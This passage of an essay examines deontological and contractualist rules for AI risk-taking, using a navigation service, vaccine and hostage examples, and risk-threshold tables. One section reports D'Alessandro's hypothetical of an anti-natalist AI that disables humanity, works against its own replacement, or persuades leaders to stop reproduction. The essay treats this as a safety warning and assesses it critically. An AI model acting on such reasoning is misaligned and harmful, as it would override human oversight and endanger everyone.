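MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response to the paralysis argument. The argument depends on distant harms being much larger than foreseeable near-term benefits, so it may not apply to acts that aim to improve the very long-term future, such as preventing human extinction. They admit that this would be extraordinarily demanding, since people would have to devote their whole lives to posterity. It would also be a strange rule for a navigation service, because the service could help someone get to the dentist only if the trip served the distant future.

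### Could a rule against harm make an AI dangerous?

An AI that refused to do anything would be useless, though it might seem safe. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI with strong rules against harm might not even be safe. Deontology, the view that people have duties that do not depend mainly on producing the best results, looks like a safe basis for an AI's ethics because many versions of it put avoiding harm first.

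Suppose an AI believes that causing harm is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater. Everyone who is born will feel both pain and pleasure, and in a typical life the pleasure may not be dramatically greater. The AI could conclude that it is wrong to create people, a view known as anti-natalism. It may also expect humans to use it to settle other planets or create digital minds, which could lead to 10²³ new lives or more. It would then believe that it was about to take part in an enormous wrong.

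The natural reply is that the AI would refuse to help, or shut itself down. Deontologists usually say that a rule against killing forbids each agent to kill, even to reduce the total number of killings. An AI that accepted this would not attack people to stop them from having children.

D'Alessandro gives several answers. Some philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now if nothing else will keep it from committing a larger one later. An AI that agreed might compare the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today with the 10²³ it expects to help create, and decide to disable humanity first. If it merely refused to help, its developers would probably replace it, and it might regard the replacement as a future version of itself whose acts it had to prevent. Even an AI that ruled out force could try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should stop reproducing.

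Each of these steps is possible, but the danger depends on many of them. The AI has to give harm a lot of extra weight, apply that weighting to having children, consider itself responsible for its successors, and act on its conclusion with little doubt. A person who concluded that humanity should go extinct would usually take that as a sign that their reasoning had gone wrong. D'Alessandro replies that developers cannot count on an AI to do the same. This is a fair warning about a system built on a few strict principles. It applies less directly to models whose developers ask them to weigh many considerations and respect human oversight, though it would matter again if those models came to put avoiding harm above everything else. D'Alessandro also endorses Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument. That reply would remove one source of the danger, but it is unclear whether creating a person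 counts as raising that person's risk.

Developers could add an absolute ban on serious harm, but D'Alessandro thinks this is harder than it seems. Nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so banning every such act would leave the AI able to do almost nothing. Banning only acts above a certain level of risk requires a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Such a ban also doesn't tell the AI which act to choose when every option is forbidden, and it is important that the AI choose 1,000 deaths over human extinction.

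Ignoring the number of victims would be worse. On some deontological views, a million deaths are no worse than one, because no person suffers more than one death. One proposal is to choose between a small group and a large one by a lottery weighted by their size. D'Alessandro points out that in a choice between losing half the population and losing all of it, the lottery would give only two-to-one odds against extinction.

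### Limits based on numbers

The navigation AI still has to decide about the new routes. The table lists invented variations for testing the rules a developer might give it.

| What the AI might do | People at risk | Added risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the new routes | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| Make 1,000 changes like that one | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
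| Introduce the routes in one country | 50 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.5 |
| Send traffic down roads popular with cyclists | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Send one man across a flooded bridge | 1 | 9 in 10 | 0.9 |
| Install an update that will kill either every user or nobody | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

The simplest rule would let the AI ignore any risk of less than one in a million to any one person. This rule permits the new routes, but it would also permit them if they saved no time and only took drivers past more advertisements. It also permits each of the 1,000 changes, because the AI considers them one at a time, even though together they would kill about 10,000 people.

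The developer could make the AI add up the risks it imposes on each person. If the total allowance were one in a million, the AI could make 100 changes of this size, even if they were pointless, and would then have to reject the next one no matter how useful it was. The developer would also have to decide when the allowance resets and whether risks from other companies' systems count towards it.

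Instead, the developer could forbid anything with more than one expected death. That would block a worldwide launch of the new routes, but the company could launch them separately in 20 countries of 50 million people each. Each launch would pass, with half an expected death, and every user would face the same risk as before. The rule would also let the AI send a man across the flooded bridge, because his 90% chance of dying is only 0.9 expected deaths. And it would forbid a vaccine that killed ten people and saved 10,000, unless the AI could subtract the lives saved.

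### Each person's prospects

Frick's approach does not need a cut-off. It is a form of contractualism, the view that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person, without adding up different people's complaints. Frick judges each complaint by the person's prospects before anyone acts.

Rüger sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

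- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of complete health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About 1,000 children will die, and nobody knows which.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names are known because of their genes.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, a child's expected outcome is worth 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1. For each of the million children, a parent who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2. If the doctors use Vaccine 2, they can tell every family, whatever happens, that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom they knew Vaccine 3 would fail.

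This reasoning supports the new routes. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one in 100 million chance of death shortens life by about 13 seconds on average, and the routes save an hour. Splitting a policy into smaller changes does not get around the test. A change that saved each user only one second at the same risk would fail, because one second is less than 13, and 1,000 such changes would fail together for the same reason.

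The test's weakness is that it depends so heavily on what the AI knows. Rüger imagines that doctors have identified the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure has erased the names. Each child's prospects now look as good as with Vaccine 2, so Frick's test permits Vaccine 3, although the same 1,000 children will die.

Rüger makes the point more starkly with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages and leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If nobody can see who is inside, each hostage's average prospect is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's test then favors killing whoever is in the weak box to spare 25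 people a fairly minor injury. An AI with access to medical records or travel histories could often work out who is in the weak box, so under this test it has another reason not to look.

The test also has problems when some people bear the risks and others get the benefits. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped, or use the money to lower 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because certain death gives him a stronger claim than anyone facing a 3 percent risk. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that if there were enough other miners, the company should let Jones die, and that contractualism needs an additional principle to reach this answer.

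The problem is worse with a billion people. If an AI could either rescue one person from certain death or remove a one in 100 million risk of death from each of a billion others, comparing individual claims would always favor rescuing the one, even though removing the risk would save ten people on average. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that judging prospects beforehand gives implausible priority to identified victims over statistical ones.

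Other contractualists consider the complaints people will have once the outcomes are known. Someone will almost certainly die because of the new routes, and no other user's lost hour is as serious as a death, so the AI would have to reject the routes, and a great deal else for the same reason. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if they applied to ordinary risky conduct.

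Rüger would soften this approach by considering how likely the deaths are. That helps, but an AI that looked only at the chance of somebody dying would get the last row of the table wrong. The new routes are almost certain to kill someone, whereas the update has only a one in 100 million chance of killing anyone. The AI would therefore give far more weight to ten scattered deaths from the new routes than to the update, which could kill a billion people.

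### Reasonable care towards everyone

A duty of reasonable care has no fixed limit on risk. The AI has to weigh the danger against what it would take to prevent it.

Suppose the AI finds that avoiding a few especially bad junctions would prevent eight of the ten deaths and add two seconds a year to each user's travel time. Each user would gain about ten seconds of life on average, so launching the routes without this precaution would be careless, even though the added risk to any one user is tiny. Once the AI has taken the precaution, the remaining two deaths may be acceptable in return for saving a billion people nearly an hour each, much as societies accept some deaths in return for having roads.

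A duty to everyone need not forbid everything, because Cardozo and Andrews both condemned only unreasonable risks. On either judge's view, a woman who drives carefully to the supermarket has done nothing wrong to anybody, whatever her trip leads to in 200 years. In the paralysis argument, by contrast, every harm a person causes counts against the act, even if the person was careful.

The disagreement between the two judges matters much less when an AI can foresee harm to almost everyone, because both would have it take care towards all billion users. The remaining question is how much risk it may impose on them, and for what purpose. Courts sometimes refuse to recognize such large duties because the damages could ruin a company, but that does not justify ignoring the ten deaths when the AI chooses the routes.

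Splitting the policy up makes little difference under this rule, because the AI has to justify every risk, including the small ones. But weighing total harms against total benefits can hide who bears the risk. Sending traffic down the cyclists' roads would also cause ten expected deaths, which the billion hours saved might seem to justify, but each cyclist would face a one in 1,000 chance of being killed for other people's convenience. That is an average loss of about 350 hours of life per cyclist. Frick's question about each person's prospects is a useful check on the total, though not a replacement for it. The update that might kill everyone needs a separate check, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

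Reasonable care is also easy to abuse, because a company that wants to launch the new routes can always find a large number to weigh against ten deaths. D'Alessandro's definition of a safe AI requires a similar judgment. It says the AI must not "unduly" harm people, and he leaves engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what "unduly" means. For a service with a billion users, the decision should not be left to the AI or its developer alone, because the people at risk have no practical way to refuse the risk.
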